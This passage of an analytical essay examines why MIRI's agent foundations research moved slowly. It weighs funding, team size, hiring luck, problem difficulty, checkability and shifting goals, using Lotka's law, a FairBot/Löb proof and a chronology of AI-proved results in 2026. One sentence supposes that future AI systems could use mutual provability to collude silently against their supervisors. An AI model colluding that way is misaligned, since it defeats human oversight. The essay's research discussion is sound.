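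The grant that Open Philanthropy turned down would have come closer to a real test. Agent foundations was still MIRI's main research in 2016, and four to six more people would have at least doubled a team of the size Garrabrant describes. By the time MIRI had that much extra money, it was mostly hiring engineers for other work. Donors then gave it $25.8 million in 2021, and it ended that year with net assets of $29.6 million. From then on, a shortage of money at MIRI cannot explain why so few people worked on agent foundations, because its leaders could have paid for more and chose not to.

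### The habits of one organisation

If a hundred organisations had worked on agent foundations, some would have been run well and others badly, and these differences would have partly cancelled out. But MIRI did most of the work, so the field's record also reflects MIRI's own strengths and weaknesses.

Some of MIRI's slowness may have come from a lack of supervision, which has nothing to do with agent foundations as a subject. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's advisers compared the five results they reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and they thought a supervised student would have done substantially better. In 2019 MIRI described its structure as "pretty flat" and wrote that individual judgement and taste largely determined its more mathematical research.

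Their comparison is rough. MIRI had chosen the five results from the previous 18 months, and at Open Philanthropy's request it favoured work by newer staff. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers with limited time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. Freedom can help researchers, as it may have helped the HHMI investigators, but those investigators were already established scientists when they received it, while most of MIRI's researchers in 2016 were fairly recent hires.

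Location may also have affected MIRI's pace. When the pandemic closed its Berkeley office, many of its researchers moved into shared houses in quieter, more rural areas. They reported "surprisingly large benefits", including shorter feedback cycles and quicker decisions to drop unpromising work. MIRI began to consider leaving Berkeley for good. These are impressions from an unusual year, and people often enjoy a change of scene for a while. Still, if moving helped that much, MIRI's earlier pace was partly due to its location.

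MIRI also recruited from a small circle, generally hiring agent foundations researchers it had got to know through LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum, local discussion groups and its own events. This was a sensible way to find people who already cared about an obscure subject, but it meant that new recruits had often learned the subject from MIRI and were less likely than outsiders to notice a mistake in its approach. Open Philanthropy was concerned that MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia, and thought that MIRI's way of communicating had made some AI researchers reluctant to work on the alignment problem.

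Together, these habits probably made agent foundations look slower than it needed to be, so blaming the whole delay on funding or checkability overstates the effect of either. I am not very confident of this, because MIRI's researchers had no classes to teach, and most of them might never have worked on these problems without MIRI.

Even insiders struggle to tell whether an organisation or its subject is responsible for poor results. In 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, reported that the research he had been most excited about since 2017 had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the domain or the underlying theory. That programme was separate from agent foundations, but Soares had helped to run it and could read all its unpublished work. Outsiders trying to explain the pace of agent foundations have much less information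 than he did.

### How much depends on who the four are

A team of four may also be slow because of who happens to be in it. In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists and physicists and found that their output was very uneven. For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 had two and about 11 had three. The number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n², a pattern now called Lotka's law. If the law holds exactly and nobody writes more than 100 papers, the 6% of authors who write ten or more produce about 45% of all papers.

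Productive scientists also affect the people around them. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower. Since the deaths had nothing to do with the collaborators' abilities, this is fairly good evidence that losing an eminent scientist slows their collaborators down.

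A later study of 452 such deaths, by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen, found by contrast that researchers who had never collaborated with the star began to publish about 8% more in the star's field. Eminent scientists seem to help their collaborators and discourage outsiders, perhaps without meaning to. In a field as small as agent foundations, one or two people could easily be responsible for much of the pace, whether fast or slow.

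A made-up example gives a sense of scale. Suppose that the output of individual researchers follows a lognormal distribution with σ = 1, which means that the logarithm of output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher at the 90th percentile then produces about 13 times as much as one at the 10th, and the top tenth produce 39% of the total. For one researcher, the standard deviation of output divided by the mean is

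√(e − 1) ≈ 1.31

For the average of n researchers drawn independently, this number shrinks by a factor of √n. It is 1.31/2, or about 66% of the mean, for a team of four, and 1.31/20, or about 7%, for a field of 400. A team of four can therefore move at half the expected pace just because of whom it hired, while a field of 400 that moves that slowly must have something wrong with it beyond bad luck in who its researchers are.

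A small team can be above or below its field's average by chance, but it is more often below, because a few exceptional people raise the average and most small teams don't have one. In this example, nearly two in three teams of four include nobody from the top tenth, while a field of 400 has about 40 such people. Anyone who judges a field by one small team will therefore underestimate its pace more often than not.

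This assumes that MIRI drew its researchers at random, but it looked for unusually able people. If it found them, the bias reverses, because an ordinary team would have been even slower and the obstacles must have been greater than they look. The argument from MIRI's record assumes that the team was able, but we have no independent measure of its ability. Judging ability by the results would be circular, since the argument is meant to explain those results.

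Colleagues also have a lot in common. They read the same drafts and pick up each other's assumptions, so their successes and failures tend to come together. If the correlation between any two colleagues' output is ρ, the number for the average of n people becomes

1.31 × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

The table compares independent researchers with researchers whose outputs have a correlation of 0.3, again an invented figure.

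| Number of researchers | Variation if independent | Variation if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 90% |
| 12 | 38% | 78% |
| 400 | 7% | 72% |

A larger team would solve most of the small-sample problem if its researchers' results were independent. But when colleagues share a bad assumption, it holds all of them back, so studying 400 of them adds little to studying a few. Even a MIRI a hundred times larger would therefore have been weak evidence about research outside MIRI.

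The table includes a row for 12 researchers because MIRI's team changed. Garrabrant divides MIRI's work into three eras, which he names after Yudkowsky (2001 to 2013), Benya Fallenstein (2014 to 2016) and himself (from 2017). He reports that almost all the people involved changed from one era to the next. If each era had four researchers, the record covers about 12 people instead of four, and luck in hiring matters less.

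But the eras overlapped. Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Abram Demski and Soares wrote a paper together in 2016, and ProPublica's lists of MIRI's best-paid staff still include Fallenstein in 2024, though not necessarily for work on agent foundations. Yudkowsky was there throughout. The later researchers also inherited their predecessors' research problems. *Embedded Agency*, the team's best-known later account of its subject, grew out of Garrabrant's attempt to explain why anyone would be interested in what MIRI was already working on.

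Turnover also slows research. New researchers need time to learn what their predecessors knew, and some of that knowledge was never written down. Three successive teams that each work for a few years will usually make less progress than one team that stays together, which makes the problems look harder than they are.

### Do other groups supply more cases?

Several people outside MIRI work on related questions, and their progress might show how much of MIRI's pace was specific to MIRI. They would help most if they had come to the subject independently, with different colleagues and funders, but few of them did.

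Vanessa Kosoy is the clearest example of overlap. She and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when none of one's hypotheses about the world is exactly right. MIRI listed it among its own most interesting public work of 2020, when Kosoy was a MIRI research associate. An earlier paper of hers was among the five results that MIRI sent to Open Philanthropy in 2016. By mid-2024 her approach had a base outside MIRI. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, described several researchers who were extending it and hoped for money from ARIA, a British government research funder. Progress since then might count as a separate case, but treating all of Kosoy's work as one would count her years with MIRI twice.

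Readers might also compare MIRI with the theory group at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021. The group studies how to make reasonable estimates without a proof, which is close to MIRI's problem of logical uncertainty. The two are connected through Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI years earlier and was one of the four advisers who reviewed its work for Open Philanthropy in 2016. Open Philanthropy noted that, of the four, he had thought about the relevant topics longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. It later funded his organisation too.

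John Wentworth, an independent researcher, wants a general theory of agency that would apply to bacteria as well as to people and AI systems. He has never been on MIRI's team, which makes his work a somewhat better case. But he and Garrabrant each describe the other's programme as similar to their own, and they have discussed the same problems on the same forum for years. His record is also that of a single person, where luck in individual talent matters most. In the lognormal example, one researcher's output varies by 131% of the mean.

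Academic work is further removed. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities use causal diagrams to define what an agent is and work out its incentives. Others work on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can reach good outcomes together. Some of this work builds on the result by Bárász and colleagues about programs that read each other's source code. Andrew Critch, a former MIRI researcher, has worked on that question.

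These academics have colleagues, journals and funders that MIRI mostly lacked, and if they move faster, that lack may partly explain MIRI's slower pace. But people who want to publish in machine learning conferences also pick problems that they expect to solve and that reviewers can assess. Their faster pace could therefore come from easier problems, more money or better checking, and a comparison that ignored the choice of problems would exaggerate the benefits of money and checking.

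The number of independent cases is therefore smaller than the number of groups. If the results of any two of n cases have correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the effective number of cases as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Suppose that MIRI, Kosoy, the Alignment Research Center, Wentworth, the causal modellers, the cooperative AI researchers and MIRI's former staff are seven cases, and that ρ is 0.5. Together they count as only 1.75 independent cases. The true correlation is unknown, and it is surely lower for the academics. Ignoring it makes people too confident in whichever explanation they prefer, funding or checkability, without favouring either.

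The staff who left MIRI in 2024 are an interesting case because their funding changed while the people and many of the problems stayed the same. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, written a little over a month after he lost his job, Demski reported that he had not yet secured any funding and had opened an account on Patreon, where readers can support a writer's work. A reader who was helping the team find a new home commented on MIRI's announcement of the departure that the team had not settled on a leader or a shared agenda, and that an umbrella organisation for individual researchers seemed likely in the short term.

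If the researchers' work slowed down after MIRI withdrew its support, blaming lost income alone would exaggerate the effect of money, because they also lost an organisation and daily contact with colleagues. Demski had already spent much of his research time in early 2024 on the decision to close the team, and later spent time on grant applications and looking for work. MIRI made the cut because its leaders doubted that the work would succeed in time, so it was far from random. And two years is a short time in a subject where MIRI itself considered several years between sizeable results normal.

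Iliad has brought many of these people together at a series of conferences, beginning in the summer of 2024. According to a copy of the programme on Longterm Wiki, the second, ODYSSEY, drew more than 100 researchers for five days, and the list of confirmed attendees included Wentworth, Critch and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center. Iliad also planned a smaller meeting on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, for which Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025), in *Announcing*, expected about 35 people. The topics Iliad listed included decision theory and logical induction, both familiar from MIRI, as well as causality and learning theory.

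Thirty-five people are nearly nine times the average number of researchers Garrabrant gives for MIRI. If they all worked on agent foundations full time, they would complete 40 researcher-years in about 14 months. In the lognormal example, the standard deviation of their average output would be 22% of the mean if they were independent, but about 75% if the correlation between any two were 0.3. Regular meetings may well speed up their research, but they also make a correlation like this more likely.

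## Were the problems hard to check, or simply hard?

Nobody chose MIRI's problems because they looked easy, and a larger, better supervised team would still have faced them. Hard problems take a long time even when anyone can check the answers, so difficulty alone could explain MIRI's pace, without poor checkability or a lack of money.

### Problems chosen for their importance

Most researchers can choose questions they have some hope of answering. A doctoral student with a hopeless topic may never get a degree, so supervisors steer students towards questions just beyond what people already know. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky's pessimism about alignment, Paul Christiano writes that researchers in other areas pick benchmarks they can make progress on, or theoretical problems that existing techniques can reach. He adds that people chose alignment because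 it was important, and nobody was making sure the problem was "soluble or tractable".

The size of the problems a team works on can greatly affect how many it solves, even when solutions are easy to check. Suppose that research problems come in five equally common sizes, which take 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years to solve, and that anyone can check a solution in a minute. A team has 40 researcher-years, about as many as Garrabrant's figures imply for agent foundations at MIRI. If the team takes on only problems of the two smallest sizes, it will solve about seven. If it picks the most important problem regardless of size, it has a 40% chance of solving it. If other people have already solved all the problems of those two sizes, the team will solve none.

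Soares and Fallenstein preferred problems that few others were working on, which makes the last case relevant to MIRI. But they also screened their topics for tractability, by which they meant that a problem was concrete and allowed some immediate progress. This is a much weaker requirement than being solvable within a few years. A team can make immediate progress on a problem that would take 1,000 researcher-years to solve by proving theorems about toy models, as MIRI did for agents that reason about their successors. Still, the screening probably made MIRI's agenda more tractable than alignment as a whole, so Christiano's point is somewhat weaker when applied to that agenda.

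Christiano does not infer from MIRI's failures that its problems were very hard. MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for corrigibility, the property that makes an AI system accept correction or shutdown by people. He considers this "not much evidence" that corrigibility is unworkable, because society had put very little total effort into alignment and because he thinks MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. He gives little argument for this harsh judgement of MIRI, but if it is right, MIRI's failures are weak evidence of how hard the problems were, and the explanation that they were simply hard is as unproven as the competing explanations.

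### Questions that leave the field

A field can also look slow because people stop counting its successes as part of it. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell observed that once definite knowledge of a subject becomes possible, the subject "ceases to be called philosophy, and becomes a separate science". Astronomy and the study of the mind, now called psychology, were both once part of philosophy. Philosophers are left with the questions that nobody can answer definitely yet. Russell therefore thought much of philosophy's uncertainty was only apparent, although he also thought some of its questions were beyond the human intellect.

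A field's unanswered questions can all be vague even if vagueness never slowed anyone down, because making a question precise is often most of the work of answering it. Suppose a field starts with ten vague questions, and over 50 years researchers make four of them precise and answer them. If those four move to other departments, a visitor will find only six vague, unanswered questions and may conclude that vagueness prevents answers. In 1935, mathematicians had no agreed definition of what a mechanical procedure can compute. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each published a definition in 1936, and questions about computation became ordinary mathematics. Those questions had been hard to check partly because nobody had yet done the work of defining computation.

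One result in agent foundations partly fits Russell's pattern. Bárász and colleagues, including Christiano, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, answered a precise question about when programs that read each other's source code can cooperate, and researchers in cooperative AI have since built on the answer. MIRI's researchers were left with the vaguer question of what else would be different if a program's output were different. Anyone who looks only at this leftover question will see very little progress.

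But the precise question came from outside agent foundations. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz published a paper about players who submit programs that can read each other. In his construction, a program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, a restriction that Bárász and colleagues removed. Their paper is also still listed among MIRI's publications, so anyone who counts MIRI's results will find it. In this case, at least, the fact that the question left agent foundations distorts the general impression of the field more than it distorts the record of what MIRI achieved.

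### What people can check in one theorem

The same result shows that only part of the work is hard to check. A reader can ask whether its proof is valid, whether its definitions capture the intended notion, and whether it helps make AI systems safe.

The simplest program in the paper is FairBot, which plays the prisoner's dilemma once. It cooperates if it can prove, in ordinary arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. As long as everything provable in arithmetic is true, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

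It is less obvious what happens when FairBot plays another FairBot. Each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other, so one might expect both to give up and defect. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, and let □P mean that arithmetic proves P. The argument then goes as follows:

1. By FairBot's code, if a proof of P exists, FairBot cooperates. So □P → P.
2. Anyone can derive this implication within arithmetic, because it follows from the code alone.
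3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that if arithmetic proves □P → P, then arithmetic proves P.
4. So a proof of P exists, and both programs cooperate.

A logician can check this proof in a few minutes. Fallenstein and two colleagues later used the proof assistant Agda to check several versions of Löb's theorem itself. FairBot is an idealised program, because it has to know whether a proof exists anywhere in an infinite list. Critch later proved a version of the result for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, and people can check that proof too.

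Whether FairBot captures rational choice is much harder to settle. Against a program that cooperates with everybody, FairBot cooperates and gets 3 points, when defecting would have earned 5. Bárász and colleagues describe another program, PrudentBot, which defects against this unconditional cooperator but still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. PrudentBot scores higher than FairBot against the unconditional cooperator, but it is easy to write an opponent against which it scores lower. If the opponent cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with the unconditional cooperator, FairBot gets 3 points and PrudentBot gets 1. Which program chooses more rationally depends on which opponents one should expect, and none of the theorems settles that. Neither program supplies the general rule that Soares and Fallenstein wanted, since the researchers wrote both by hand for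 one kind of game.

People can sometimes check a definition well enough to agree on it. Church and Turing started from very different ideas of computation, but their definitions picked out exactly the same functions, as did a third that Gödel had proposed. Nobody can prove that these functions are the ones people informally call computable, but the agreement persuaded nearly everyone that they are. Agent foundations has had no comparable convergence on what a rational agent is.

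It is harder still to tell whether the theorem about FairBot makes AI systems safer. Today's systems are large neural networks, and nobody can prove much about what they will do by reading their weights. Even if future systems could prove such things about each other, they could also use that ability to cooperate against the people who supervise them, without communicating. The theorem's usefulness depends on what future AI systems will be like, and experts disagree about that.

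Christiano thinks that verifying a solution is much easier than finding it in virtually every domain of research and development. He is surely right about FairBot's proof, since inventing the program and noticing that Löb's theorem applied took far more insight than following the four steps. His claim is less convincing for the other two checks, because nobody has said what evidence would complete them. Agent foundations contains fuzzy tasks in this sense, but it also contains a large amount of ordinary mathematics that is not fuzzy.

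### Checkable problems that stay open for a century

Mathematicians can check their work better than almost anyone, yet some of their famous problems have stayed open for generations. Asya Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports a study by AI Impacts, the research group that MIRI housed. In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and, if it had been resolved, when. It updated the list in 2020. It then used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical research for estimating survival times when some patients are still alive at the end of the study. In this study, unresolved conjectures are treated like the surviving patients.

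An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely. The share of conjectures still open t years after someone proposed them is therefore about

S(t) = 2^(−t/117)

By this formula, mathematicians resolve about 6% of such conjectures within 11 years, 26% within 50 years and 45% within a century. If agent foundations had consisted of five independent conjectures of this kind, there would have been a 72% chance that all five were still open after the 11 years from 2013 to 2024.

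Bergal lists several biases in the estimate. People may remember an old conjecture better if somebody eventually proved it, which makes the half-life look too short. But a conjecture may have become famous because it was unusually hard, which makes the half-life too long for conjectures in general. The study also measures calendar time, not effort. Many mathematicians worked on some of these conjectures for decades, while others probably went years without a serious attempt. Agent foundations, unlike the set of conjectures, was also never a list of yes-or-no questions. For these reasons, 117 years is a poor forecast of how long a theory of agency should take.

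The study is more useful as evidence about choosing problems. Famous conjectures resemble Christiano's description of alignment, because people care about them whether or not anyone knows how to solve them. Most mathematicians spend most of their time on smaller questions. The American mathematicians in Borjas and Doran's data averaged a paper every two and a half years, and each paper presumably contained at least one new result. Proofs in those papers must meet the same standard as proofs of famous conjectures, so checkability does not explain the large difference in pace, and much of it must come from difficulty.

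### What AI systems proved in 2026

The half-life of 117 years describes mathematics before AI systems could do research in it, and that changed very quickly in 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives a chronology, and some of the main results up to September are below. Lean and Isabelle are proof assistants, and Erdős problems are the many questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind.

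| Month | Result | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems | A second AI system translated them into Lean |
| February | Two AI systems attempted ten lemmas from mathematicians' current research | Experts accepted about five solutions from one system and six from the other |
| May | An internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument |
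| July | Claude Fable 5 helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions | Others verified it in Isabelle within a day |
| August | OpenAI's Astra produced results on ten open problems | Lean certificates for all ten |
| September | An OpenAI model produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with an added force | A Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines, though critics doubted that it matched the claim |

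The early successes depended heavily on which problems were chosen. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described the models of that spring as very good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones, and said there were many unreported failures. One of the Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved had appeared in a Chinese selection test for school students in 2012. Google DeepMind's Aletheia went through 700 Erdős problems and solved four open ones on its own.

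Later results were harder to dismiss as solutions to easy problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the computation needed to find all ten August results would have cost roughly $2,000 at the company's commercial prices. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that such models were dramatically changing how people do mathematical research.

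OpenAI's release of 6 October was much larger. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave an internal model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families. Each family contains a main result and its consequences, companion arguments or alternative proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

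About 42% of the main results had a computer-checked Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within days, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits the company's own audit with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

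The share of results that were formally verified varied a lot by subject. In theoretical computer science, *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted 121 problems in the collection, and Lean had fully verified all but 22 of them. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

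Even the validity of a proof can take a lot of work to check without a formal version. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged in February that correctness was hard to establish without experts for the ten research lemmas. Liu reports that OSVerify, which looks for errors in written proofs, found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI manuscripts in one test. Liu helped build OSVerify, so an independent test would be more convincing. A mistake in a proof also does not always make the theorem false, and Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the October results to be correct or fixable.

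If each family answers one of the problems OpenAI posed, the model solved about 9% of them. OpenAI could publish those solutions and drop the rest. Sutherland wanted it to publish the failures too. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had come up with some of the questions itself, which would have made it even easier to choose questions the model could answer. MIRI could not drop 91% of its problems, because it wanted answers to particular ones.

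In November, however, an AI system helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859 and that nobody had chosen for being easy. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with Claude, as a Lean library of 17 million lines. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof as correct a day later. A problem can therefore be very hard to solve even when its solution is quick to check. The check did not require full human understanding of the proof, which the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said nobody yet has, in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*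 (2026).

The year's results also suggest that a shortage of effort had been holding back some checkable problems. The standard of proof stayed the same while the amount of capable research effort available grew enormously, and many of the problems were solved. Checkability probably helped too, because developers can train a model on mathematical problems whose answers a program can check. But the results don't show what the same increase in effort would do for work that people cannot check, and deciding between the explanations of MIRI's pace would require knowing that.

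### From the formal statement back to the claim

A proof assistant checks that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. Somebody still has to check that this statement means what the mathematician intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because the natural numbers include no negatives. Someone who forgets this may write a statement that looks like the intended theorem but is false or much easier to prove. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes spotting such mismatches as a second bottleneck, which becomes more important as Lean code gets easier to produce.

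Chen and colleagues tested their system on 143 problems in theoretical computer science. Nearly all the formal statements it wrote passed Lean's checks for correct code, but only 57% to 62% expressed the original claim faithfully. The others changed something that mattered, such as an assumption or the range of cases covered, so a valid proof of one of them would have proved the wrong theorem. Critics raised the same kind of objection to OpenAI's prominent Navier–Stokes proof.

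For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had already closed this gap. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib before Alpöge announced his proof. His checkers only had to confirm that his library proved that statement, and two independent tools did so. Because other people had chosen the definition, nobody could accuse him of picking a convenient one.

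In agent foundations, by contrast, finding the right statement was often the research problem. If MIRI could have asked today's best AI mathematician for a theory of logical uncertainty in 2014, the AI might have produced hundreds of definitions within a week, with a machine-checked theorem about each. Soares and Fallenstein did not know which properties to ask for, so they would have had no reliable way to choose among the definitions.

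Such a system could still have saved them time. Researchers often reject a definition after finding that it has an unacceptable consequence, as Sawin and Demski did for the distribution of Hutter and colleagues. An AI system could look for such consequences in hours, leaving people with fewer candidates to judge. The overall speedup depends on how much of the work is deriving consequences, which nobody has measured for agent foundations.

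Some evidence suggests that AI systems are weaker at organising mathematics than at proving theorems. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with Mathlib and measured how far each proof could shrink if its writer proved every repeated piece once and reused it. Mathlib's proofs had already achieved 73% of the possible reduction, and OpenAI's only 31%. The comparison is rather unfair to the AI system because mathematicians edit Mathlib specifically so that others can reuse it. But noticing that several arguments share one reusable idea is close to the skill needed to choose a good definition, and success at open conjectures is only weak evidence of that skill.

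Attributing all of MIRI's slowness to poor checkability or to funding overstates that factor's effect, because it includes any delay caused by the difficulty of problems chosen for their importance. The overstatement is probably larger for checkability, because poor checkability can be a result of slow progress as well as a cause. Unsolved problems in agent foundations tend to lack agreed definitions, which a successful solution would often supply, so some of the work was hard to check because it was unfinished.

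## Did the goal stay fixed long enough for progress towards it to be measured?

Measuring the speed of research requires a goal that stays the same. MIRI changed its main direction four times between 2014 and 2023, and midway through it stopped publishing most of its results. Its leaders twice lost hope in a line of research because it was too slow, but they were judging its pace against a deadline.

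### Four changes of direction

Soares and Fallenstein organised the 2014 agenda around three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, specifying goals that are good for people, and making sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Four of the six topics belonged to the first. They were decision theory, logical uncertainty, reasoning about more intelligent successors, and "realistic world-models", which concerns how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent itself. The other two topics, value specification and error tolerance, covered the second and third challenges. The agenda had no deadline. Soares and Fallenstein expected the work to help whether smarter-than-human systems arrived "in ten years or in one hundred years".

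Two years later MIRI (2016) announced a second agenda, which would take about half of its research effort. Jessica Taylor led this work, which mostly addressed error tolerance and value specification and assumed that future AI systems would resemble the machine learning systems of the time. According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), the work was less obviously tractable than MIRI's other research, and the people doing it moved on to other projects.

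The next change came in 2017. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff now thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, might arrive sooner than they had expected. MIRI began to explore new directions that relied on writing software. MIRI (2018) described one of these, without technical details, as a search for new foundations for optimisation. It wanted methods that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains today's neural networks.

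The new directions were MIRI's largest focus until 2020, when its leaders lost confidence in them. MIRI looked for a replacement for more than two years, then made policy and public communication its top priorities in 2023. By June 2024 MIRI was trying to convince policymakers and the public that governments should shut down development of the most advanced AI and build an "off-switch" for it.

Agent foundations research continued until the team left in 2024, but its share of MIRI's work kept changing. If half of the research effort goes to a different agenda, a year includes only half a year of work on the old one. Dividing the results in agent foundations by everything MIRI did from 2013 to 2024 therefore makes the research look slower than it was. This error doesn't favour either funding or checkability as the explanation, but it exaggerates the shortfall to be explained.

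The goal of agent foundations also became harder to define. In 2018 Soares described the purpose of all this research as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but need not confuse a student today, because Georg Cantor and others worked out better concepts. MIRI hoped its solutions would let future developers see the problem clearly, but did not expect them to show anyone directly how to build a safe AI system.

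Deconfusion may only have been a better description of what MIRI had always wanted, since the 2014 comparison with Shannon's idealised chess player already suggested that goal. But it changed what counted as success. Logical induction is at most a partial answer to a few of the questions on the 2014 agenda, but it was a clear success as deconfusion, because a few years earlier nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements. Soares conceded that, for the time being, people would have to recognise deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations.

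A team that can describe its goal to fit its results will look faster than it was. This bias is in the opposite direction to the one from miscounted effort, and it is probably weaker, because the argument from MIRI's record judges the team by the general theory it never reached. A more generous description of the goal doesn't change that judgement much.

### MIRI's marks for itself

From 2015 to 2018, MIRI rated its own progress in each research area on a scale where 1 meant "limited", 3 "modest" and 5 "sizable". Soares forecast these ratings until Garrabrant took over in 2018. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) lists the forecasts and ratings for the first three years. Each cell below gives the forecast, then the rating.

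| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and learning about a world that contains the learner | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Reasoning about successors | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| Value specification | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 |

These marks are a poor measure of speed, even if MIRI was honest. Each one reflects the most important result of the year in its area, so ten modest results get the same mark as one. Adding the marks would not help because, as MIRI warned, three "limited" marks do not amount to one "modest" mark.

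The row on successors shows that a slow period can be misleading. In August 2016, MIRI had seen no major theoretical breakthrough on this topic since late 2012, and had made it a lower priority, partly because it doubted that many easy gains were left. Soares had forecast a 1 for the year, but the area earned a 4, and another 4 in 2017. Most of this progress came from methods that MIRI was also using for logical uncertainty and decision theory. Somebody who judged agent foundations by this problem in the summer of 2016 would have wrongly concluded that it was stuck.

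Error tolerance and value specification, the focus of the machine learning agenda, never scored above 2. So the areas where effort grew most in 2016 did not make the most progress. This counts slightly against the idea that MIRI only needed more people, but the agenda was new and MIRI cut it back within about a year.

In 2017 Garrabrant redrew the categories, merging most of the last three into one called "robust delegation". He used the new categories for his 2018 forecasts. In the old categories, Soares's forecasts for 2016 were wrong by 0, 0, 3, 2 and 1, an average of 1.2 points. In the new ones they were wrong by 0, 0 and 1, an average of 0.33. As MIRI itself pointed out, the large errors mostly cancelled out, because Soares had been too pessimistic about successors and too optimistic about the other two topics. The new categories therefore make MIRI look much better at predicting its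 own pace than it was.

In MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), the area that had earned a 5 in both 2015 and 2016 got a 1 for 2018, against a forecast of 3. Decision theory got a 2 instead of the expected 3, and robust delegation a 1 instead of a 2. These low marks don't necessarily mean that research slowed, because they covered only published work, and MIRI kept more of its research private that year than Garrabrant had expected when he made the forecasts. They also left out a result on logical uncertainty that he thought deserved a 2, because he counted it for 2017, when the team produced it, although the write-up appeared in 2018.

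MIRI warned readers not to take the 2018 marks as a measure of its overall progress. It made no forecasts for 2019 because it could not predict what it would disclose. That leaves four years of marks, and the last year isn't comparable with the first three. Reading the 2018 drop as a slowdown would understate the speed of agent foundations research by an unknown amount.

### Open Philanthropy's review

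Open Philanthropy made the most systematic outside measurement of MIRI's pace in 2016, when it was deciding how much to grant MIRI. It asked its four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) to review MIRI's recent work, and it hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as external reviewers. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The grantmakers and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

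MIRI supplied five results that it considered especially noteworthy:

| Result | Topic | Reviewers | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar, on a proof system that reasons about systems like itself | Self-reference | Two advisers, one outsider | Technically impressive |
| Kosoy, on "optimal predictors" | Logical uncertainty | Two advisers, two outsiders | Very mixed |
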